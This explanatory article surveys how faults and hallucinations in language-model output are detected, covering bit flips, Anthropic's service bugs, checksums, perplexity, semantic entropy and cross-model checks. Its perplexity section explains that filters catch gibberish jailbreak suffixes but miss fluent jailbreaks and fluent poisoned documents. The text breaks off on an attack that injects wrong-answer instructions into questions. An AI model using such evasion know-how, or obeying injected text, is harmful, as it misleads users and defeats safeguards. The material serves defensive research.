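Faults did the most harm in the last three or four of a model's roughly 30 layers of calculation, because few layers remained to dampen them. In longer answers, faults did more harm at a few tokens than elsewhere. When the researchers injected 100 faults at each of several points in one math solution, accuracy stayed near 100% at most points but dropped by up to 10% at two. Huang and colleagues suspect that these tokens are ones like the numbers used in a calculation. If so, such faults would be a particular risk when extracting totals from bills.

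The effect of a flip also depends on the number format. In float16, which has five exponent bits instead of eight, flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small number by 65,536 instead of 2¹²⁸. Such flips still cut one model's BoolQ accuracy to 62.8%, while flips elsewhere left it at 80.5% or higher. Of the formats Huang and colleagues tested, whole numbers recovered best from flips and bfloat16 worst.

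### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Most planted faults involve one bit, but a software fault can disturb a whole service. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse replies. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping bugs:

| Bug | What the software did | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, from August 5 | Sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts | Worse replies, with no distinctive sign |
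| Server settings, from August 25 | Gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code |
| Token selection, from late August | Sometimes dropped the most probable token | Worse replies to a prompt that might work normally the next time |

The routing bug first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad replies while others had none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message.

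The token-selection bug was harder to spot than stray foreign characters in an English reply. In the invoice example, the model correctly gives "180" the highest probability. If the software drops that token, it has to choose from the rest, and the total may well come out as 4,810, which is wrong but reads perfectly well.

That bug had two causes. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, the program that prepares code for Google's chips, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it in August, when its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second error, in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The shortcut's result could change depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether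 debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's own quality tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." A model that makes and then fixes a small error in a program still passes the test, even though the user saw the error. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Engineers did not at first connect the surge of complaints on August 29 with that day's change in traffic.

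Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. One software developer, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), found it odd that the company's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. An ordinary software test would compare them with the correct results and fail automatically if they differed. The criticism seems fair for this bug, because a test can check which of several numbers is largest without judging the quality of a reply.

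Explicit errors are noticed much faster than faults that leave the text readable. According to Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing bug began. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an outage in which about 10% of requests failed outright. The failures began at 17:23 UTC on June 16, and the first public notice followed six minutes later.

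### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar episode followed the next year despite better server tests, because the faults were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again found three causes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, a trade-off it later reversed. On March 26, it introduced a bug in how Claude Code stored earlier reasoning. On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, which lowered the quality of its code.

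The March 26 change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn of the session. Claude kept editing files without the record of why it had made its previous edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each message was still fluent, and the fault was noticeable only across a whole session.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers later gave it the faulty code and the related code, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers saw a 3% drop in one test only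 after they ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time.

Users' own records provided some evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files straight away. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes identified in the report. A company that keeps complete logs can look for this kind of shift without access to the model, although an ordinary change in the company's work could also cause one.

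### Checksums on stored numbers and calculations

A checksum can catch a flipped bit that no reader would notice. Yamamoto and Matsuura added one to vLLM's cache. The software computes a checksum for each shared block of numbers when the block is complete, and again before each reuse. If the checksums differ, it discards the block and has the model process the opening text again.

The check caught all 120 bit flips in the test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 clean requests. Speed did not measurably change, at 13.8 tokens per second with the check and 13.7 without. The check would probably slow a busy service more. The test handled one request at a time on a machine whose main processor and graphics chip share memory, while most servers would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes from the graphics chip for every block they check. The check also misses a flip that occurs just after it runs,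 or before the software has computed the first checksum.

*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a check on the model's weights that needs less than a kilobyte of memory and misses only a few bit flips, mostly in the lowest bits. Its developers call the missed flips safe because they don't noticeably change the model's perplexity. Some may still be unsafe, since average perplexity over many texts can stay the same while individual replies change.

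A stored checksum is no help when the fault occurs during a calculation, because there is no earlier correct result to compare. Engineers can instead use a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a model's work. Suppose the computer multiplies two small tables of numbers:

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = A × W = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying [4 6] by W gives [62 72], and the columns of Y must add up to the same two numbers. If a flipped bit turns 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the check detects the error. But the check can miss errors that cancel out. If Y came out as [23 18; 39 54], all four entries would be wrong, but every row and column would still have the right sum.

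Napolean and colleagues tested an existing checksum method on 320 random faults and on 240 error patterns they had built to cancel out, which are unlikely to arise by accident. The method missed 6 of the random faults and all 240 of the built patterns. Their own check multiplies the result by numbers drawn at random after the calculation, so a fault cannot reliably cancel out, and it caught all 560 errors. It took 11% to 49% as long as the multiplication on the two largest matrices, and three times as long on the smallest. In a prototype with the medical model, it reduced speed by 30%, while a simple checksum built into the multiplication caused no measurable slowdown. Once a check had found a fault, repeating the calculation was always faster than locating and repairing the wrong number.

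Operators can reduce the overhead by checking only the most fragile steps. Huang and colleagues estimate that protecting about 31% of the multiplication work would prevent 80% to 90% of the loss in accuracy. But even a perfect checksum only confirms that the numbers match what the model stored or should have computed, so it would not catch a model misreading a bill on healthy hardware.

### Fixed test prompts and clean runs

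Customers of a hosted model can't put checksums on its memory, but they can regularly send it prompts with known answers. An invoice company might submit the same 200 bills every night and count the wrong totals, paying only for the extra requests. To have a 95% chance of reaching at least one affected server, a tester needs about 18 independent requests when a fault affects 16% of traffic, but about 370 when it affects 0.8%. During Anthropic's routing bug, requests sent in one session would not have been independent, because they tended to go to the same server.

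A test request can reach a faulty server and still get the right answer. If only 5.8% of affected replies were wrong, as in the medical test, a tester would need about 6,500 requests to have the same chance of seeing one wrong answer from a fault in 0.8% of traffic. Small drops in quality are also hard to detect. For a model that normally scores 80%, clearly distinguishing a fall of three percentage points from chance takes around 1,400 questions before the change and another 1,400 after it, or fewer if the same questions are used both times. Even a perfect score on the test bills doesn't show that the model has read a new customer's bill correctly.

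Comparing each reply with one from a known healthy system given the same request is more sensitive, because it detects any changed word. It roughly doubles the computation and works only if the model always picks the most probable token and the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, since otherwise two healthy runs can differ. Huang and colleagues tested a version that computes only the first token twice and starts again if the two results disagree. It caught 82.2% of the harmful faults they had planted in the early stages of a reply and increased the time to the first token by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the cache, which both attempts then used.

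In the medical test, a full comparison would have flagged 73 of the 86 replies with a high-order flip, only five of which had a wrong answer. The flags would help an engineer find a faulty chip, but someone looking for wrong answers would still have to check all 73 replies. They would also have to check the replies that matched, because OpenBioLLM got 17 of its 60 questions wrong before anyone flipped a bit, and a clean run would have repeated those answers.

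## Checking how predictable the text is

Comparing a reply with a clean run requires a second, healthy copy of the model. A cheaper check needs only the reply and a language model to score it. The scoring model reads the reply token by token and records the probability it would have given each one. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

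N is the number of tokens, p(token) is the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. Very predictable text scores close to 1, and random characters can score in the thousands.

### Why one wrong word hardly changes the score

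Suppose a 20-token sentence correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a second version names Sydney instead. A third text is half gibberish. With invented probabilities, the scores work out like this:

| Text | Sum of log p | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 19 tokens averaging −0.5, "Canberra" at p = 0.4 | −9.5 − 0.92 = −10.42 | −0.52 | 1.68 |
| False: the same 19 tokens, "Sydney" at p = 0.02 | −9.5 − 3.91 = −13.41 | −0.67 | 1.96 |
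| Half gibberish: 10 tokens averaging −0.5, 10 at p = 0.0001 | −5 − 92.10 = −97.10 | −4.86 | 128 |

"Sydney" is 20 times less probable than "Canberra" but raises the perplexity by only 16%, because the formula averages over all 20 tokens. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, replacing one token in a text of N tokens multiplies the perplexity by (old probability / new probability)^(1/N), which here is 20^(1/20), or 1.16. In a 200-token reply, the same replacement would add only 1.5%, and a small change of wording could easily have a larger effect.

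*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The sentence with the typo keeps its original meaning, but its perplexity is over four times that of the sentence with the opposite meaning. Even the correct sentence scores higher than the half-gibberish text in the table, partly because four words give the model little context. A threshold that suits one scoring model and text length may therefore be useless for a different model or length.

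### Sliding windows and per-token scores

A sliding window reduces the effect of averaging. The software computes perplexity over a few tokens at a time, such as 10, moves along the text and keeps the highest result. For a window that contains the key word, perplexity is 1.72 with "Canberra" and 2.32 with "Sydney", a difference of 35%, compared with 16% without the window.

A per-token score involves no averaging. One divided by the token's probability, for example, is 2.5 for "Canberra" and 50 for "Sydney". A per-token score can also show where the problem is. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong.

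But scoring fewer tokens at a time also makes correct but unusual tokens stand out, such as a rare surname or the first digits of a phone number. If 2% of the correct tokens in a 500-token reply have a probability of 0.02 or less, ten of them will score at least as high as "Sydney". Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) make a similar point about windows in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Because an isolated spike is weak evidence, their detector looks for uncertainty that keeps rising over many tokens. This method is better suited to detecting a long planted passage than a single wrong date.

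A false word can also be the most likely one. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4, the false sentence scores 1.65 and the true one 1.68. Any check for surprise would then rate the false sentence as better. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations about facts the model had learned, and found that between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

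### The filters of 2023

Perplexity filters became popular as a defense against gibberish added to a forbidden request to make a model answer it. In 2023, researchers showed that software could search for strings of characters that had this effect, most of them unreadable. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones scored above 200.

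Some ordinary prompts scored even higher. They were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. The attack prompts were long because each was a full request plus the added string, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. In their test, it detected 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 attacks that people had written in ordinary prose.

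Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-text filter and a 10-token window on five models. Each let through at most 1% of the gibberish attacks. Almost all of the attacks that also aimed for low perplexity passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The windowed filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, against 6% for the whole-text filter. Jain and colleagues considered these false-alarm rates too high for a filter that rejects whatever it flags, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks.

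A filter that Google tested on its Gemini models also worked extremely well on attacks that people can't read and poorly on those they can read, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

### Tests on fluent text

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested whether perplexity could pick out misleading documents, which lead a question-answering system to give vague answers. They mixed 236 to 275 of these with nearly 500 ordinary passages for each of three sets of questions, and scored everything with Llama-2-7B:

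| Questions | AUROC | Mean perplexity, ordinary passages | Mean perplexity, misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 0.548 | 29.0 | 12.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.760 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 0.197 | 20.1 | 11.4 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank items the wrong way round. On the financial questions, a random misleading document had higher perplexity than a random ordinary passage in only 19.7% of pairs, so a filter that flags high perplexity would mostly discard good documents.

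Reversing the filter to flag low perplexity would raise the AUROC on the financial questions to 0.803 but lower it to 0.452 on the general questions and 0.240 on HotpotQA. Someone who doesn't already know which documents are misleading can't tell which rule to use. Even on the financial questions, the reversed filter would tend to remove the clearest legitimate passages.

Comparing means can also hide a difference between ordinary and misleading passages. On HotpotQA the two means are almost equal, yet the AUROC is 0.760. Most ordinary passages probably scored below the misleading ones, while a few scored very high and pulled up the ordinary mean. Those high-scoring passages also make an AUROC of 0.760 less useful than it sounds. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues found that any threshold low enough to catch the misleading documents also flagged many legitimate ones.

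Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a filter with a 10-token window on readable prompts that try to persuade a model to break its safety rules. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks. The records come from only 100 prompts, each tried on six models at five thresholds, so the test is smaller than it looks. Still, a filter that catches none of 100 prompts probably detects fewer than about 3% of similar ones. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because the attacks scored no higher than ordinary prompts.

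*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used biomedical texts to compare gibberish and fluent versions of false material planted in documents that a model will read. The median log-perplexity was about 5.0 for one gibberish method and about 1.0 for both the fluent false documents and the ordinary ones. These values correspond to perplexities of roughly 150 and 2.7.

They also had a reviewer model, GPT-4o mini, sort planted documents from ordinary ones. It caught all the documents from two gibberish methods, but only 2.6% of the fluent MIRAGE documents and 1.1% and 0.6% of those from two other fluent methods. It flagged no ordinary documents, so its AUROC for the MIRAGE documents works out to about 0.51, barely better than guessing. It evidently responded to the same broken wording as the perplexity filter, so running both would have added little. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and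 a stronger reviewer that can look up the facts might do much better.

### Why the result carries over to a model's replies

All of these studies tested the input to a model, not its replies. The result should still apply to replies, because the formula uses only the tokens and their probabilities. It doesn't account for who wrote the text or whether it is true.

Replies may be even harder to check, since a model builds them from tokens to which it assigns high probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that false statements arise in training when a model can't distinguish them from facts, and that most tests then reward a confident guess over an admission of doubt. Such a false statement is as predictable as a true one to the model that wrote it, and quite possibly to other models with similar training.

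Direct tests on long replies gave similar results. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) scored names, dates and citations in answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Per-token perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the real items, it caught only 8.8% of the invented ones, slightly fewer than random flagging would. A Claude model with web search labeled the items, and when Obeso and colleagues checked this kind of labeling, a person agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. But labeling errors can't explain the poor result, because a detector trained on the model's internal signals, covered in the next section, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the same data.

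*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) compared several simple per-token scores on five sets of questions, including entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The best simple score averaged an AUROC of about 0.64 on one model and 0.55 on the other.

Predictability scores look better on short answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on trivia questions with a token margin, a score based on how far the model rated its chosen token above the alternatives. The AUROC was 0.718 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.887 for Qwen2.5-3B, but both figures are very uncertain because the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) also found that token probabilities predicted hallucination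 better than any other single feature it tested. The other features were counts of how often the words appeared in the training data.

Answer length probably explains much of the difference. When the whole reply is "Sydney", the score reflects almost only the fact in question, whereas the score for a long reply mostly reflects its wording.

Which model supplies the probabilities also seems to matter. Liang and Wang's AUROC on trivia answers was only 0.30, but one model had written the answers and another had scored them. The second model's probabilities reflect only what it would have been likely to write, so they can't show whether the first model gave two answers similar probabilities, as the first model's own can. For short factual answers, then, a low probability from the model that wrote the answer is a reasonable basis for rechecking it, but a high one is weak evidence that it is right.

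### Garbled, collapsed and wrong-language replies

Perplexity is still good at detecting replies that have visibly broken down. In Chen and colleagues' test, gibberish scored more than 50 times as high as ordinary text, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The check also takes little computation because a model already computes the probabilities as it writes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that a well-built filter might need no extra computation.

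For hardware and software faults, though, a separate, healthy model should do the scoring. The Anthropic servers that put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, for example, could have assigned those tokens a high probability. Stray characters are easier to detect by scoring short windows of text than by scoring the whole reply. A healthy model might give such a token a probability of 0.0001, which would raise the perplexity of an otherwise ordinary 200-token reply by about 4% but more than double the perplexity of the 10-token window around it.

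When the entire reply is in the wrong language, the result depends on the scoring model. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes its probabilities for other languages as weaker and less stable. GPT-2 would probably flag an unexpected reply in Thai, but also one that a Thai customer had asked for. A multilingual model could assign both replies high probability and flag neither. A simpler method is to have a program identify the reply's language and compare it with the one the user requested.

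A filter that looks only for high scores could miss collapsed replies that are stuck in a loop, so it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Repeated fragments, like those in the bit-flip tests, become easy to predict once the repetition has started, which lowers their score. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in 20 exclamation marks scored below 18, while the attack strings all scored above 200. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, likewise found that repeated text scored below the average for clean text.

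Both limits should come from known good replies of the same kind. Jain and colleagues took their threshold from one set of prompts, and it wrongly flagged about 6% of another. Code, web addresses and mathematics score high even when they are correct, so a company whose model writes customer letters and software needs separate limits for each. If it sets the upper limit for letters at the score that one good letter in a thousand exceeds, it can expect about one false alarm per thousand letters, as long as the letters don't change much.

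## Asking the model again and reading its internal signals

A reply's predictability depends mostly on its wording, and a model can word the same fact in many ways. A consistency check instead asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling on, and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well and vary if it is guessing. Other checks read the numbers that the model computes as it writes. Both kinds of check can catch errors that perplexity misses, but they have trouble detecting errors that the model makes every time.

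### Comparing a reply with fresh samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes an early version that needs only the model's text. The software samples 20 more replies to the same prompt. For each sentence of the original reply, it prompts a language model once per sample to judge whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. For example, a sentence about someone's birthplace scores 0.75 if the answer is "no" for 15 samples and "yes" for the other five.

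The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. Their measure was roughly the percentage of flagged sentences that were false, averaged over all thresholds, so random flagging would score about 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5. For ranking whole passages by accuracy, four samples worked nearly as well as 20.

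These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since few people would use a model that gets three in four sentences wrong, but one comparison is still useful. Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The score across all sentences hardly changed (93.6), but the score for detecting wholly invented sentences in partly correct passages rose from 53.2 to 65.3. Fresh samples seem to be a poorer substitute for a source when a passage mixes fact and invention.

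### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduced the agreement between answers to a single number. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer implies the other, given the question, and then whether the reverse holds. If both do, the answers belong together, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one meaning.
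3. Take p, the share of answers in each group, and compute H = −Σ p log p, using the natural logarithm.

The result is in units called nats. Here is how it comes out for the question "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 | 0.90 |
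| Ten different cities | −10 × 0.1 log 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Canberra ten times | −1 × log 1 | 0 |
| Sydney ten times | −1 × log 1 | 0 |

This version only counts answers, so it works with any model that returns text. Another version weights each answer by its probability and performs about equally well.

The score describes the question, not any particular answer, so six votes for Sydney, three for Canberra and one for Melbourne would also give 0.90. This means it can miss chance errors. If a model misreads the printer's bill once as 4,810 euros and then reads it correctly nine times, the nine-to-one split gives only 0.33 nats, and a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the wrong total. SelfCheckGPT's approach would give that total the maximum score of 1, because none of the other nine readings supports it. For extracting data, comparing the reply with the repeats is probably better.

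A score of zero also doesn't guarantee that the model always gives the same answer. If the model outputs "Sydney" 90% of the time, ten samples will all be "Sydney" in about 35% of cases (0.9^10), and five samples will in about 59%.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of the time on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Some of the mistakes came from grouping answers by meaning. In one case, a model dated the launch of a British broadcaster's digital service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, and the software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

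Longer replies take more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had software split each text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question. Even for a single short answer, grouping ten sampled answers that all differ requires 45 comparisons, each in two directions.

More recent results suggest that the extra samples don't always justify the added computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of predicting which mathematics problems a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve. The methods were compared by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. Semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75, and measuring how many of the five agreed scored 0.78. The lowest token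 probability in one answer scored 0.76 with about a fifth of the computation.

### Errors that survive repetition

Checking whether a model repeats its answer gives ten identical wrong answers the same score as ten identical right ones, so no threshold can separate them. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these repeated errors stubborn hallucinations. They suggest that the model memorizes a mistake or a misleading shortcut during training, which makes the wrong answer as stable as a correct one.

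*The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "flickering" errors, where the answer changes between runs, from "ghost" errors, where it stays the same. Across twelve combinations of models and question sets, disagreement between runs detected flickering errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but ghost errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. Part of that gap arises because the errors were sorted by nearly the same statistic the detector uses. Without sorting, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.66 for LLaDA, a model that refines a whole passage over several steps. How well a consistency check appears to work therefore depends heavily on which kind of error is more common.

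Liew and colleagues propose a remedy that looks at how firmly an answer is anchored in the model's weights. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of a given answer. Software first finds the name in the reply, such as "Christopher Nolan" in an answer about who directed *Inception*, and computes the gradient for that name over the weights in the model's last block of layers. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again:

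score = size of the first gradient × (1 − similarity of the two gradients)

The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example, a gradient of size 2 with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.1, while one of size 3 with a similarity of 0.4 scores 1.8. The reasoning is that a fact learned from many contexts depends on many weights, so noise has little effect on it, while a memorized error depends on a narrow arrangement of weights that noise disrupts.

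To test this, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. On two Llama models and three question sets, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, against 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probably stayed above 0.5 because the filter let through some questions with slight disagreement. The improvement varied a lot. With Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.78, but with Llama-2-7B on trivia it rose by only 0.01.

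The method is not yet ready for everyday use. It needs the model's weights and an extra backward calculation for each gradient, and it works only on answers that contain a name or something similar. It can also flag true but rare facts, because a model may have memorized those from only a few examples too. The results may also depend on the amount of noise. In one comparison by Liew and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 as the noise level changed, although they describe the results as stable.

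### Rewording the question

A simpler way to disrupt a repeated error is to reword the question between attempts. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions using paraphrases that gave no hints, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions that the models had first got wrong. For another 36%, the models stayed wrong and confident throughout, and for the remaining 2%, they never got the answer right but expressed doubt at least once. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort questions stably into these three groups.

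When a sentence added to one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed doubt rose to 32%. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of the remaining errors on average, compared with 34% of the persistent errors before the change, although the individual detectors differed widely.

Readers who compare this work with Farquhar and colleagues' will run into a clash of terms. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For Kim and colleagues, it is an error that no rewording corrects. The two meanings overlap in only one case:

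| What happens on repeated attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes wrong, sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Above zero |
| Always wrong, with different answers | Confabulation | Confabulation | Above zero |
| Same wrong answer to this wording, right answer to another | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion | Zero, unless the software rewords the question |
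| Same wrong answer to every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Zero |

The third case is the practical reason to reword the prompt. Ten paraphrases have a reasonable chance of exposing that error, which ten copies of the same prompt would miss. Detecting the fourth case requires evidence from another source.

### False claims that follow other false claims

An error that began as a guess can become stable in a long reply. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had a Claude model search the web to check each claim in long answers by Qwen3 models. In answers from the 8-billion-parameter model that mixed true and false claims, 29% of the claims that came right after a true one were false, compared with 50% of those right after a false one.

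Semantic entropy was lower on these follow-on errors. For the same model, it averaged 0.255 nats on the first false claim in a reply and 0.167 nats on false claims that came directly after another false claim. The drop was between 28% and 34% across the four model sizes tested. There were also far more follow-on errors (10,900) than first errors (2,858).

Chakrabarti found that the model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first false claim but fell by half within one token. Its disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Both signals seem to fade because the model keeps later text consistent with its earlier error, as when it writes a cover note that matches a wrong invoice total.

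This doesn't show how many follow-on errors a detector would miss. Chakrabarti compared false claims with other false claims. If true claims score even lower, semantic entropy could still separate the true from the false. The models were also small, and nobody checked a sample of the labels by hand. Still, someone who finds one invented detail in a long reply should distrust the sentences that build on it, even if they score well. Asking about each claim in a new conversation, without the earlier sentences, might also help.

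### Asking a different model

If a model repeats its mistake when asked again, a different model might not make it. Comparing answers across models works best when the models make different mistakes. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be correct on more than 99% of questions.

Real models fall well short of that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

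When two models each pick at random among three wrong options, they agree a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement also depends on how tempting the wrong options are, so a figure such as 87% partly reflects the exam. Agreement is also higher between models that have more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of it between models from the same developer, and two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so cross-checking with the two best models may provide less independence than expected.

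Multiple choice could exaggerate the problem, because it offers every model the same few mistakes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) avoids this limitation by counting the names of software components that models made up while writing code in the programming language Rust. More than one model invented 55% of the false module names, but only 25% of the other false names. So models often make up the same plausible detail even without a list of options, though how often depends on the kind of detail.

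Agreement looks more reliable in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all gave the same wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the automatic grader marked six unanimous answers wrong, but two of these were correct and had been rejected because of their format. In one of the four real errors, a chemistry problem, the models all made the same assumption and arrived at the same wrong number. The error rate among unanimous answers must be higher than four in 198, since the models can't have been unanimous on every question.

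Combining both checks by asking several models several times still misses some errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it, on average in about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's. The study is small, and one comparison rested on only 12 questions.

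*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a second model to measure how improbable the first model's answer is. This requires less computation than generating text with the second model, because it takes only a single pass. The method is appealing for catching confident errors, but the choice of second model probably matters a great deal. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences with other models' probabilities, some of those models did little better than random, apparently because they would have phrased even true sentences differently.

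Disagreement between models is a good reason to check the answer against a source. Agreement is some evidence that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but much weaker evidence on a specialized legal question, where the models may all make the same plausible mistake.

### Uncertainty when someone has altered the question

Uncertainty can also rise because someone has interfered with the model's input. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who adds text to the user's question before it reaches the model. They tested seven models on trivia and general-knowledge questions, keeping only the questions each model had answered correctly without interference.

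They then measured how uncertain each model was while answering, using token probabilities instead of the meanings of repeated answers. For every model, they trained classifiers to tell altered questions from ordinary ones by these measurements alone:

| Text added to the question | Answers that became wrong | Average AUROC of a classifier trained on this change |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give a wrong answer | 55.3% | 0.948 |
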